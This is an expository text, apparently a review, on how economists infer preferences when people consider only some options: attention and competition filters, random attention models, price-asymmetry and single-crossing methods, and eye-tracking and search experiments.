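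Suppose that elimination is not transitive, so that t eliminates y and y eliminates x, but t does not eliminate x. Only t survives from the menu {x, y, t}. Removing y from the menu brings x back to the shortlist, even though the person had already eliminated y. Such a shortlist is still a competition filter but not an attention filter, and Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which choices from such shortlists create a cycle in P.

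Another model assumes that people consider only options they can justify, meaning options that come top by at least one of their criteria. This produces an attention filter if every criterion ranks all the options, but may not if some criteria are incomplete. For instance, a diner might rank pasta, curry and soup in that order for health, and rank curry above pasta for price without knowing the price of the soup. On the full menu, the diner can justify only the pasta. If the soup is removed, curry comes top for price, so removing an option the diner wasn't considering changes the consideration set.

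No amount of choice data can distinguish between two models that produce the same choices. If someone's choices fit an attention filter, the person may therefore have been unaware of some options, or may have looked at every option and deliberately ruled some out.

### When the analyst sees only some menus

The condition that P has no cycles applies when the analyst knows the choice from every menu. Ten options give 1,013 menus of two or more, so in practice the analyst sees choices from only a few. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) work out what can still be tested with such limited data.

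When the data don't include choices from every menu, the analyst can infer preferences less precisely. Suppose someone picks a from {a, b, d, e} and b from {a, b}. Removing both d and e changed the choice, so the person must have considered at least one of them on the larger menu and preferred a to it, but the analyst can't tell which one.

The same reasoning applies whenever the person picks x from menu S and a different option y from menu T, although both options are on both menus. Then x must rank above something that is only on S, or y must rank above something that is only on T. Otherwise, the person overlooked every option that is on just one of the menus. Removing those options would change neither consideration set, so the person would have to choose both x and y from the same reduced menu, which is impossible. De Clippel and Rozen's working paper *Bounded Rationality and Limited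 Datasets* (2020) proves that the observed choices fit an attention filter if and only if some ranking satisfies all of these restrictions.

Finding such a ranking is easy if each restriction concerns what ranks below one particular option. The analyst builds the ranking from the bottom:

1. Find an option that doesn't have to rank above anything else, and put it in the lowest free place.
2. Cross out every restriction that this satisfies.
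3. Repeat with the remaining options. If every remaining option still has to rank above another, no ranking works.

Suppose that a must rank above d or e, d above a, and e above b. Only b doesn't have to rank above anything, so it goes at the bottom. Then e can be placed, followed by a and d, so the ranking from top to bottom is d, a, e, b. If e had to rank above a instead of above b, the procedure would place b and then stop, because a, d and e would each have to rank above an option not yet placed.

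The procedure works for attention filters if the data include, for every two menus with conflicting choices, the menu of options they share. Without those menus, a restriction can involve two different options at the top, as in "x above v, or y above w". De Clippel and Rozen prove that the general problem is then *NP-hard*. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly, although small data sets remain manageable. Competition filters are much easier to test because every restriction is a direct comparison between two chosen options, so the analyst only has to look for cycles.

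Earlier tests for incomplete data made a mistake that is easy to overlook. They checked whether a ranking and an attention filter could explain the observed choices, but applied the attention rule only to observed menus. de Clippel and Rozen show what can go wrong with six choices:

| Menu | a, e | e, f | a, b, d | a, d, e | b, d, e | b, e, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | e | f | d | a | b | e |

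If the person ranks the options a, d, e, b, f, they could have considered the chosen option and everything below it each time, and no two observed menus contradict the rule. But there is still the question of what this person would choose from {b, d}.

Removing d from {a, d, e} changes the choice from a to e, so a ranks above d. Removing b from {b, e, f} changes the choice from e to f, so e ranks above b. When the person picked d from {a, b, d}, they must therefore have overlooked a, so they would also pick d from {b, d}. When they picked b from {b, d, e}, they must have overlooked e, so they would also pick b from {b, d}. They cannot pick both, so no attention filter can explain these choices, although they would pass the earlier tests.

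The penalty method assigns consideration sets only to the occasions in the data, so an analyst who combines it with attention filters must also check that the attention-filter rule can hold on unobserved menus.

### Requiring a minimum number of options

An analyst who assumes an attention filter can often infer very little. Freer and Nosratabadi prove that, under either an attention filter or a competition filter, the analyst can rank one option above another only if the first option is part of a direct reversal, meaning that the person picks it from one menu and something else from another, when both options were on both menus. A longer cycle is not enough. Mara's three choices from pairs form a cycle, with pasta over curry, curry over soup and soup over pasta, but without her choice from the full menu the analyst would learn nothing from them. The analyst also learns nothing from consistent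 choices, since the person might have considered only the chosen option each time.

Freer and Nosratabadi address the problem by assuming that people always compare at least two options. A choice from a pair then reveals a preference directly, while a choice from a larger menu gives partial information that other choices can complete. If someone picks a from {a, b, d}, then a ranks above b or above d. If the same person picks b from {b, d}, then b ranks above d, so a ranks above d in either case.

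The same idea works with a higher minimum k, where the person considers at least k options, or the whole menu if it has fewer. Masatlioglu and colleagues had already pointed out that a minimum of two would reveal the complete ranking if the analyst saw a choice from every pair.

The minimum is a fixed limit, whereas the penalty method applies a penalty that increases with how much is overlooked. A minimum of two rules out consideration sets of one option and treats a set of two the same as a set of twenty. If Mara and Theo always consider at least two dishes, they consider both dishes on any two-dish menu. But Mara's choices from pairs form a cycle, and Theo's put soup last even though he picked it from the full menu, so the minimum-size model cannot explain either person's choices. The penalty method would still rank the possible explanations by how much Mara or Theo must have overlooked.

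### What the minimum adds in an experiment

Freer and Nosratabadi tested these ideas on data that Yuta Inoue and Koji Shirai had collected from 113 students at Waseda University in Japan. The students chose between ways of receiving 2,400 yen in instalments over five months. For example, one option paid 800 yen each after one, three and five months, and another paid 1,200 yen each after one and five months. Every student chose from the same 20 menus, which each contained two to eight of the ten options.

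About a third of the students made choices that fit a stable ranking with full consideration. More than 90% made choices that fit an attention filter, and more than 90% made choices that fit a competition filter. Freer and Nosratabadi also counted how many of the 45 possible comparisons between two options an analyst could settle from each student's choices. The average was about 28 (63%) under full consideration, but less than one (at most 2%) under either filter.

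The typical student picked about five different options over the 20 menus. Each of these ranks above at least one other option under full consideration, but the median number that could do so under either filter was two.

The attention filter alone revealed no preferences for 63% of the students. About half of these students had made consistent choices, and the rest had been inconsistent in ways the rule cannot use. The next table shows how the results change as the minimum rises. The third column gives the share of simulated people choosing at random who fit the model, and the last column covers only the students who fit.

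| Minimum number considered | Students who fit | Random choosers who fit | Comparisons revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attention filter alone) | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| 8 (full consideration) | 34% | 0% | 63% |

The attention filter alone fits every student, but it also fits almost anyone who chooses at random, so this fit is weak evidence for it. Raising the minimum to two excludes about 1% of the students and more than half of the random choosers, and reveals 20% of the comparisons. A minimum of three reveals another 15% of the comparisons but no longer fits 11% of the students. A minimum of four adds only nine percentage points and excludes a further 19% of the students.

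One way to weigh fit against permissiveness is to subtract the third column from the second. The result is 4 points for the attention filter alone, 53 for a minimum of two, 64 for three, 68 for four and 34 for full consideration. By this measure, a minimum of three or four is best. But 11 of the 20 menus had four options or fewer, so a minimum of four assumes full consideration for most menus.

The six menus with only two options account for part of the gain. When consideration sets must contain at least two options, these menus directly settle six comparisons, or 13% of the total. But minimum sizes still help when the analyst leaves these menus out, because the analyst can combine partial conclusions from larger menus.

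The attention filter's contribution is less clear. Freer and Nosratabadi also tried a model that required consideration sets to contain at least two options but set no other rule about how they form. It revealed about 20% of the comparisons, much the same as when they combined the minimum with an attention filter, a competition filter or a shortlist. Nearly all the information about preferences therefore came from the assumption about size. This weakens the case for inferring preferences from an explicit rule of attention, at least with data like these. However, the experiment was a hard test for such rules because the students saw only 20 of the 1,013 possible menus.

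The good fit shows only that the students' choices rarely contradict the assumption that they compared at least two options every time. They chose from six of the 45 possible pairs, which left limited room for cycles like Mara's, and other experiments have repeatedly found such cycles. The minimum can also be wrong for some people, such as a car buyer who considers only one brand. For that buyer, assuming a minimum of two would produce false conclusions, while the attention filter would merely reveal less.

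### Purchases at market prices

We can infer much less from these rules when the data are purchases. The shopper bought A = (5, 2) on day 1 and B = (3, 4.5) on day 2, and could have afforded either bundle on both days. If the shopper's attention follows a filter, then A ranks above some bundle affordable only on day 1, or B ranks above some bundle affordable only on day 2.

An attention filter is compatible with either ranking of A and B. If the utility function is 2x + y, which ranks A higher, the shopper could have considered A and (3, 5) on day 1, and only B on day 2. If it is x + 2y, which ranks B higher, the shopper could have considered only A on day 1, and B and (6, 1) on day 2. A competition filter doesn't settle the ranking either, because it only restricts consideration between a menu and smaller menus inside it, and neither budget set contains the other. The area penalty, by contrast,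 favoured B.

Requiring a minimum number of bundles in the consideration set doesn't help when goods are divisible. The shopper could have compared each purchase only with a slightly smaller bundle. That satisfies a minimum of two, and the purchase has the higher utility under any well-behaved utility function. A useful minimum would have to apply to the area of the consideration set or the variety of bundles in it, and the analyst would again have to decide how to measure size.

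Demuynck and Seel's basic test for purchases gives necessary and sufficient conditions for some set of restrictions on consideration to explain a consumer's choices. They show that the same conditions follow from a model in which the consumer forms consideration sets in response to *subjective prices*, which can differ from shop prices. They then restrict the subjective prices to obtain stricter tests, and compare how all the tests perform on household consumption data.

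Any model of this kind needs some restriction. If subjective prices could take any values, the analyst could assume that they were (1, 1) on both days. A would then seem to cost 7 and B 7.5, and the utility function x + y would explain both purchases, since nobody can get more than 7 units for 7 or more than 7.5 for 7.5. Fixed subjective prices can explain any list of purchases in the same way, with a utility function equal to the subjective cost of each bundle.

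Limiting how far subjective prices can differ from actual prices makes the theory testable again. The shopper's errors must be as large as in de Clippel and Rozen's model of misperceived tastes. The shopper must have underrated the relative price of the more expensive good by at least 37.5% on day 1 if B is at least as good as A, and by at least 60% on day 2 if A is at least as good as B. An analyst who allows errors of up to 30% would therefore reject the model for this shopper, while one who allows up to 40% would accept it and conclude that the shopper prefers B.

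## Estimating how likely each option is to be considered

An attention filter is a fixed rule, so a person who faces the same menu twice considers the same options both times. Real shoppers often make different choices from the same menu. A third group of models therefore treats consideration as random and estimates both how often people consider each option and what they prefer. These models need data on choice frequencies, either from one person who chooses many times or from many people who face the same options.

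### Independent consideration

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who has a fixed ranking and notices each option with a fixed probability. This probability doesn't depend on the rest of the menu, and noticing one option makes the person no more or less likely to notice another. The person picks the best option they notice, or nothing if they notice none. The chance of choosing an option is therefore the chance of noticing it times the chance of missing every better one. If γ(a) is the probability of noticing a, then

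p(a, S) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every b on menu S that ranks above a.

Suppose someone prefers x to y, notices x with probability 0.5 and notices y with probability 0.8. They choose x whenever they notice it. They choose y when they notice y and miss x, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. They miss both with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| Menu | Chance of choosing x | Chance of choosing y | Chance of choosing nothing |
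|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| y only | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| x only | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

Removing x doubles the share of y, but removing y leaves the share of x unchanged. In this model an option can take choices only from options that rank below it, so x must rank above y. The size of the change shows how often the person notices x, which must be half the time because the presence of x halves the share of y.

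Raw choice frequencies would be a poor guide to the person's preference ranking. If the person noticed x with probability 0.3, they would choose x 30% of the time and y 56% of the time, despite preferring x.

Manzini and Mariotti also show how to find the notice probabilities without menus of a single option. If n(a, b) is the chance of choosing nothing from a menu of a and b, then

γ(a) = 1 − √( n(a, b) × n(a, c) / n(b, c) ).

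For example, if we add an option z that the person notices with probability 0.6, the chance of choosing nothing is 0.1 when the options are x and y, 0.2 when they are x and z, and 0.08 when they are y and z. The formula then gives 1 − √0.25 = 0.5, which is the probability that the person notices x.

Repeated choices can also settle questions that single choices leave open. Mara picked pasta from the full menu but soup when pasta was the only alternative, and under the attention filter those choices weren't enough to rank the two dishes. An analyst who could watch her choose many times could rank them by checking whether she chooses pasta less often when soup is added to a menu of pasta and curry. She will if she prefers soup to pasta, but if she prefers pasta, adding soup won't change how often she chooses it.

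The model is testable because it implies that removing option x multiplies the share of option y by the same factor on every menu that contains both. This assumes that each option's probability of being noticed is constant across menus. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if these probabilities can vary freely with the menu, the model can explain any choice frequencies strictly between zero and one, whatever preference ranking is assumed. They defend constant probabilities by citing van Nierop and colleagues' study of household purchases, which found at most weak correlations between the chances of considering different brands.

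*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) relaxes independence in a more limited way, by adding a network of associations between options to the probabilities of noticing them. The choice data still uniquely determine both the network and the probabilities, even if preferences are random.

Whether the person can choose nothing also matters. Suppose the person with options x and y looks again whenever they miss both. They choose x about 56% of the time and y about 44%. If x is better, a 0.5 chance of noticing x and a 0.8 chance of noticing y explain these shares, but if y is better, chances of 0.5 for x and 0.29 for y explain them too. An analyst who sees only sales, and not the customers who leave without buying, can't tell which explanation is right.

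Saying that a person noticed an option is an interpretation, even with complete data on their choices. Manzini and Mariotti point out that someone who is in the mood for each dish with a fixed probability, and would rather order nothing than a dish they aren't in the mood for, would choose in the same way as someone who sometimes overlooks dishes. If a waiter mistakenly brought a dish ranked above the one ordered, a person who had overlooked it would be pleased, unlike a person who wasn't in the mood for it.

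### Weaker assumptions about attention

*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) drops the fixed notice probabilities and assumes only *monotonic attention*, which means that removing an option never lowers the probability of a consideration set that excludes it. Independent consideration and the attention filter are both special cases of this assumption.

Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Overload*, instead assume that removing options from a menu never makes a person less likely to consider any option that remains. This restriction resembles the competition filter, but applies to probabilities.

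To compare the two assumptions, suppose that Theo eats at the canteen hundreds of times and always chooses something.

| Menu | Pasta | Curry | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta, curry, soup | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Pasta, soup | 80% | – | 20% |
| Curry, soup | – | 80% | 20% |

Under monotonic attention, soup is his favourite. If he ranked curry above soup, he would choose soup only from consideration sets without curry. None of these sets becomes less likely when the canteen runs out of curry, so he couldn't choose soup less often. But he does choose soup less often when curry runs out, so he must rank soup above curry. The same argument shows that he ranks soup above pasta.

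Under attention overload, soup is his least favourite. He chose it 70% of the time from the full menu, so he considered it at least that often. He must also consider it at least 70% of the time when the only other dish is pasta. But he chooses soup over pasta only 20% of the time, so in at least half of all choices between the two, he considers soup and picks pasta. Pasta must therefore rank above soup, and so must curry.

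Both assumptions fit these frequencies perfectly, so more data of the same kind would not resolve this conflict, but knowing how the canteen displays its food might. If a full menu makes Theo check a separate board for soup, attention overload is the wrong assumption.

These weaker assumptions protect the analyst against choosing the wrong detailed model of attention, but the conclusions are usually incomplete. Assuming monotonic attention, the analyst can often infer only part of a ranking. Attention overload can also put limits on how often a person considers an option. For instance, whenever Theo considers pasta on the full menu, he chooses either pasta or something better, which can only be curry. He therefore considers pasta between 20% and 30% of the time.

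*A Random Attention Model* suits records of one person's repeated choices from changing menus, such as supermarket scanner data, and also groups of people who notice different options but rank them the same way. Pooling people with different tastes requires further assumptions. *Attention Overload* handles these mixed groups by assuming, among other things, that people work through the options as a list and always consider both options when there are only two.

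### Asymmetric responses to prices

Analysts of real markets rarely see people choose from many different menus, but they often see prices change. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows how analysts can use these changes to separate attention from preference.

In a simple model, each customer has a default, such as last year's insurance plan, and either keeps it without looking at the others or compares all the plans. Customers are more likely to compare plans if the default's price rises, but changes in rivals' prices don't affect whether they look.

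Suppose a default plan has one rival, 30% of customers look at the rival, and 40% of those who look choose it, so its market share is 12%. Suppose also that 50% of those who look would choose the rival if it became $100 cheaper relative to the default.

- If the rival cuts its price by $100, 30% of customers still look, and its share rises to 15%.
- If the default's price rises by $100, the price gap changes by the same amount. But now 36% of customers look, so the rival's share rises to 18%.

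If everyone had compared both plans, the two changes would have had the same effect. The analyst, who sees only the market shares, can therefore attribute the difference to attention. The proportion of customers who look rose by a fifth, since 18/15 = 1.2.

For small price changes and any number of rivals, let μ be the probability of looking, p₀ and pⱼ the prices of the default and rival j, and s₀ and sⱼ their market shares. Then

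∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ) / sⱼ.

This gives the proportional change in attention but not its level. A 20% rise, for example, could be from 30% to 36% or from 50% to 60%. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone looks at the alternatives once the default becomes expensive enough, and work back from there. Alternatively, the analyst can assume that attention follows a particular curve, such as the logistic curve, in which case data at two default prices are enough.

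They also analyse a model in which customers notice each product independently, with a probability that depends on its own price. They then combine the two models in a hybrid, where customers who look beyond the default may still miss some alternatives.

In a test of the independent version, 149 Yale students made 7,450 choices from random subsets of ten products. The computer showed expensive products more often, so a model that assumed students had seen all ten underestimated their dislike of high prices by more than two-thirds. The consideration model, fitted to the same choices without information on what each student saw, produced estimates within about 15% of the benchmark.

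The main application is Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to older Americans. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl used records from 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, who each had about 12 plans to choose from. Almost 94% stayed with their previous plan. Decisions to switch were nearly three times as sensitive to the current plan's premium as to the premiums of other plans.

| | Assuming full consideration | Hybrid model |
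|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of adjusting to a new plan | $1,224 | $287 |
| People who look beyond their current plan | 100% | 15% |
| Average number of plans considered | 11.9 | 1.97 |

If everyone compares every plan, only a large switching cost can explain why so few people switch. Allowing for inattention reduces the estimated cost by about three-quarters. People also appear to like risk under full consideration but to dislike it in the hybrid model.

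These estimates assume that a dollar is worth the same to customers whichever product they buy. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, give an example where this assumption fails. Everyone considers every product, but money left over after the purchase is worth 50% more to someone who buys product 1 than to someone who buys product 2. Demand for product 2 then responds one and a half times as strongly to the price of product 1 as demand for product 1 does to the price of product 2. An analyst who assumed equal value would mistake this asymmetry for inattention.

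Symmetric demand is also not evidence of full consideration, because demand can be perfectly symmetric even when nobody considers every product, if people overlook products for reasons unrelated to price. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that when consideration sets don't respond to prices or income, a model with full consideration can always reproduce the same demand.

In a 2017 draft of their paper, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that large income effects could distort their estimates. When there are several products, an analyst can guard against this by testing whether the asymmetries follow the pattern that inattention predicts. In the Medicare data, the average premium was $415 a year, so income effects were probably small. The threefold difference in sensitivity is also hard to explain without some inattention. The exact figure of 15% is less certain because it depends on the logistic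 curve as well as the asymmetry.

### Single crossing in insurance choices

The asymmetry method works only if each product's price varies separately. In data from a single insurer, all of a household's prices often rise or fall together. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, developed a method that works with such data and applied it to property insurance.

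Households choose a *deductible*, the part of a loss they pay themselves. A lower deductible gives more cover but costs more. The method relies on *single crossing*, which means that as risk aversion rises, a household's preference between any two deductibles switches only once, from the cheaper option to the safer one. At any given price, the analyst can calculate the level of risk aversion at which the switch occurs.

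Suppose there are two deductibles, and households always consider the low one but sometimes overlook the high one. When insurance is very expensive, every household prefers the high deductible. If only 70% choose it, the other 30% must have overlooked it. Now suppose 28% choose the high deductible at a moderate price. Since 70% consider it, 28/70 = 40% of households must prefer it. These are the households whose risk aversion is below the switching point for that price. Repeating the calculation at other prices shows how risk aversion varies across households.

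Finding the exact probability of consideration requires extreme prices. If the highest observed share choosing the high deductible were 55%, households might consider it anywhere from 55% to 100% of the time. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) makes a similar point about choices between two options when some people consider only one of them. If the data include conditions under which nearly everyone prefers the first option and others under which nearly everyone prefers the second, the choice shares at these extremes show how many people consider only one option.

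The basic insurance method also assumes that price differences between households are unrelated to their risk aversion, after accounting for their other observed characteristics. Regulation makes this somewhat more plausible. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) notes that US states oversee insurers' pricing plans and forbid companies to depart from them, so an agent can't charge a customer more for seeming nervous.

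Barseghyan and colleagues also assume that price doesn't affect which deductibles a household considers. The Medicare method requires the opposite, because it can detect inattention only if prices change what people consider, so the two methods aren't interchangeable. Barseghyan and colleagues extend their method to some cases in which consideration depends on price. If consideration changes only once, at some threshold price, they can still recover preferences when all of a household's prices move together. Their more general cases require a separate source of variation for each option.

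Barseghyan and colleagues applied the model to households' choices of deductible for car collision, other damage to cars, and homes. They found that households are strongly risk averse on average, yet consider options with less cover more often than options with more. A household's attitude to risk also affects what it considers. Risk-neutral households consider each of the safer options 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households do. In the 2019 draft, they estimated that limited consideration cost households $49 on average.

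The model can also explain why an option sells well even though every household would prefer some other available option. Suppose each household prefers at least one of two alternatives to a given option. In a standard model with full consideration and random tastes, that option can't outsell both alternatives. With limited consideration it can, because some households overlook the alternatives they would prefer. For contracts that differ only in price and deductible, overlooking better options is a more natural explanation than a taste for some hidden feature.

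### How much data the methods need

The penalty method can rank bundles from one household's 44 purchases, or even from the shopper's two. The estimation methods need far more data.

| Method | Data needed | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on small consideration sets | One person's purchases and prices | A loss for each utility function, and some rankings |
| Independent consideration | Choice frequencies from many menus, including how often people choose nothing | A full ranking and notice probabilities |
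| Monotonic attention or attention overload | Choice frequencies from changing menus | Part of a ranking; attention overload also limits how often people consider options |
| Asymmetric demand | Market shares under many combinations of prices | Notice probabilities and demand under full consideration |
| Single crossing | Many people's choices at widely varying prices | The distribution of tastes, and some or all notice probabilities |

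It takes especially many observations to tell whether someone prefers an option they rarely notice. Suppose a person notices x half the time and y a tenth of the time. If x is better, they choose y 5% of the time when both are available and 10% when x is missing. If y is better, they choose it 10% of the time in both cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, an analyst would need about 430 choices with x available and another 430 without it. Few people make that many comparable choices, so applied researchers usually pool data from many people, and the results describe a population. The Medicare estimates suggest that 15% of people looked beyond their current plan, but don't identify which people did.

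The penalty method, by contrast, works for a single shopper but does not show how likely the shopper was to notice any particular bundle.

The methods can be combined, however, because notice probabilities can supply the weights for a penalty. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, the probability of a choice is the probability of noticing the chosen option times the probability of missing every better one. Only the probability of missing the better ones depends on the ranking. An analyst who already knows the notice probabilities γ can therefore find the most likely ranking by giving each option b a weight of −log(1 − γ(b)) and choosing the ranking that minimises the total weight of the better options missed. This total meets both conditions on a penalty. If people notice every option equally often, minimising it gives the same ranking as the Swaps index.

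For Theo's original seven choices, Swaps put soup last, because under that ranking he misses pasta and curry once each, while with soup first he misses soup four times. If people notice each dish 80% of the time, every miss has a weight of 1.61, so the totals are 3.22 with soup last and 6.44 with soup first. But if they notice soup only half the time, missing it has a weight of 0.69, the total with soup first falls to 2.77, and soup becomes his most likely favourite. Seven choices are too few to estimate these probabilities, so the analyst would have to estimate them from other customers' choices and assume that Theo notices soup about as often as they do.

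## Do consistent choices show full consideration?

When someone's choices fit a single ranking perfectly, the penalty method gives that ranking a loss of zero and infers preferences as if the person had compared every available option. The basic attention-filter model infers nothing from the same choices, which Dean lists as a weakness. But consistent choices can also come from a habit that has little to do with what the person likes, in which case the penalty method may infer the wrong preferences.

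### A spending rule that looks like a preference

Ines has 12 to spend each day on two goods. She always spends half on each and never considers any other bundle.

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 6) | 15 |
| Day 2 | (1, 2) | (6, 3) | 15 |

She could not have afforded either bundle on the other day, so her purchases satisfy GARP. They also match the utility function xy exactly, because each bundle scores 18, the most she could get for 12 that day. Collecting more purchases wouldn't expose the rule, since anyone who maximises xy spends half the budget on each good at any prices. (This function isn't quite well-behaved, because it stays at zero whenever Ines has none of one good. But min(2x + y, x + 2y) is well-behaved and also explains both purchases.)

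Ines would buy the same bundles whatever her tastes. Suppose her true utility is x + 3y. On day 1 she buys (3, 6), which scores 21, but (0, 12) would have scored 36. An analyst who uses the penalty method concludes that she likes (3, 6) at least as much as (0, 11), which cost only 11 that day. But (0, 11) scores 33, so she would much prefer it. Robust preference doesn't prevent this mistake, because if the loss is accurate, every well-behaved function with zero loss ranks (3, 6) at least as high as (0, 11).

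An analyst who assumes only an attention filter avoids the mistake, but would learn just as little from a shopper who compared every bundle and really did maximise xy.

Dean shows that the order in which people look at options can cause the same confusion. In Herbert Simon's model of *satisficing*, a person examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Suppose a shopper values oats at 6, muesli at 9 and bran at 4, and accepts anything worth at least 5. If she always looks at them in that order, she buys oats whenever the shop has them, and otherwise muesli. Her choices fit the ranking oats, muesli, bran, although she likes muesli best. If the shop rearranged the shelf at random before each visit, she would choose oats and muesli equally often when both were there. The analyst then couldn't rank the two, but would no longer conclude that she prefers oats.

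### Why people stop looking

Considering an option takes time and effort, so it can be sensible to ignore most of a long list. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) summarises Hauser and Wernerfelt's model, in which a rational consumer weighs the time and effort of deciding among more brands against the benefit of choosing from a larger set. The consumer decides whether to evaluate a brand at all, then separately decides whether to keep it in the consideration set. The more time and effort these decisions take, the smaller the set.

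Dean derives a stopping rule for a person who examines options one by one at a cost k each, and can go back to an earlier one. Before looking, the person knows only that each option's value u follows a distribution f. Another look is worthwhile if the expected improvement on the best option so far exceeds k. The person therefore stops after finding an option worth more than u*, where

k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, taken over all values of u above u*.

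The decision-maker needs to look only one step ahead here. The expected improvement from another look shrinks as the best option found so far gets better, so if another look isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later.

Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and each look takes 0.2 off the value the person ends up with. When the best option so far is worth 8, the next has a one-in-five chance of beating it, and the average gain when it does is 1. The expected improvement is 0.2, which equals what the look takes away, so u* is 8. On a long shelf this person looks at five products on average. If each look takes away 0.8 instead, u* falls to 6 and the average number of products looked at falls to 2.5. The number of products on the shelf doesn't affect u*.

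In other models, people choose how to pay attention. Emenuga (2023), in *Filtering Down to Size*, describes a person who chooses among rules for narrowing a menu, weighing the benefit of a larger consideration set against the cost of examining it. Caplin, Dean and Leahy study *rational inattention*, in which people decide how much to learn about each option, and show that it can be best to ignore some options completely. This view has some experimental support. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes laboratory experiments by Dean and Neligh in which participants' choices were broadly consistent with gathering information optimally, given some cost of doing so.

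The cost in these theories falls on the person choosing and rises as the consideration set gets larger, whereas the penalty the analyst assigns rises as the set gets smaller and has no effect on that person. In a market with 32 deodorants, someone with a cost of 0.2 per look would examine all of them only about once in a thousand times. Yet full consideration is the one explanation that always has a penalty of zero, so a low penalty is not evidence that an explanation is likely.

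### Watching people search

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that few studies test models of limited attention on actual choices. However, some experiments directly observe what people look at.

In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked the eyes of 41 hungry Caltech students. The students rated 70 familiar snacks, then made 75 choices from screens of 4, 9 or 16 snacks. They had three seconds for each choice and later received one of their chosen snacks.

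| Snacks on screen | Average number seen | Chose the best snack they had seen |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% |

The students chose fairly well among the snacks they saw, as consideration-set models assume. But they were only slightly more likely to look at snacks they liked, and with 16 on the screen they saw their favourite 43% of the time. A snack's position mattered much more. On the nine-snack screens, students chose the middle snack about 60% more often than average.

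Reutskaja and colleagues scored the quality of choices on a scale where 0% is the average rating of the snacks on the screen and 100% is the highest rating. Choices averaged 91% when a student's best-liked snacks happened to be where that student looked most, and 30% when the worst-liked snacks were there.

The experimenters shuffled the snacks between screens, so position didn't consistently favour any one snack. But shops may keep a product in the same place for months. A shopper who keeps choosing from the middle of the shelf may then appear to have a stable preference for whatever is there.

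The three-second limit probably made the students overlook more than they would in a shop, but the subjects who chose among sums written out in words often missed the highest one even though they had no time limit.

Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, propose recording people's provisional choices as well as their final ones, to tell overlooked options from misjudged ones. Someone who selects one option and then switches to another must have known about the first, so the switch reveals a preference. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, applied this method to the sums. Subjects could change their selection as often as they liked, and the experimenters paid them for whatever they had selected at a moment they couldn't predict. Subjects therefore had a reason to always keep the best sum they had found selected.

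Most subjects searched one sum at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough. With ten options, the estimated value that counted as good enough was about 9.5 for the easier sums and 6.4 for the harder ones. The theory predicts this fall, because harder sums take more effort to evaluate. But with forty of the easier sums the value was about 15.5, and the simple theory predicts that the number of options makes no difference.

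Reutskaja and colleagues found no such threshold for snacks. The chance that a student would stop looking rose gradually with the value of the best snack seen and with the number of snacks seen. The stopping rule therefore seems to depend on the task, but in both experiments people often chose before seeing every option.

### Making options harder to consider

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, varied how much effort it took to consider an option while keeping the options the same. They recruited 2,135 people online and collected 12,297 choices from menus of up to five lotteries. One lottery paid 50 tokens or nothing with equal chances. People could instead take a default of 12 tokens for certain.

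At the low effort level, the screen showed each lottery prize as a plain number. At the medium and high levels, people had to work out each prize by adding and subtracting three or five two-digit numbers. The default never required arithmetic. Everyone faced the same menu at all three levels, so each person's tastes should not have changed between them.

Aguiar and colleagues first tested a *random utility model*, in which people's tastes differ but everyone considers every option. The last column of the table gives the p-value for this test, and a low value counts against the model. The other columns give estimates for the menu with all five lotteries.

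| Effort | Considered all five lotteries | Missed their favourite | p-value for full consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21% | 24% | 0.90 |
| Medium | 62% | 17% | 0.09 |
| Low | 91% | 4% | 0.53 |

At the high level, choices fit the assumption of full consideration very well, although only about a fifth of people seem to have considered every lottery. An analyst who saw only these choices would have no reason to suspect that anyone had overlooked a lottery.

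The problem appears only when the three levels are combined. People chose the default more often as the arithmetic got harder, and full consideration can explain this only if their tastes changed. Aguiar and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that one distribution of tastes explained all three levels under full consideration (p < 0.002). They could not reject it when they allowed for limited consideration (p = 0.66). In their limited-consideration model, each possible consideration set has a fixed weight, and the probability that someone uses a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the sets possible on that menu. The published version, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023), also rejects random utility and finds no evidence against this model of attention.

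The shares in the second and third columns depend on this model, but the evidence that full consideration requires different tastes at different levels does not. However, the experiment tested whether a population looks consistent, which is a weaker test than whether each person is consistent. Everyone saw either the full menu or two menus with no lottery in common, so the choices at any one level couldn't show whether an individual was consistent.

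The results also don't fit the idea that everyone is rationally inattentive in the same way. If they were, some options would never be chosen, but Aguiar and colleagues did not observe this. They leave open whether people being rationally inattentive in different ways could explain the data.

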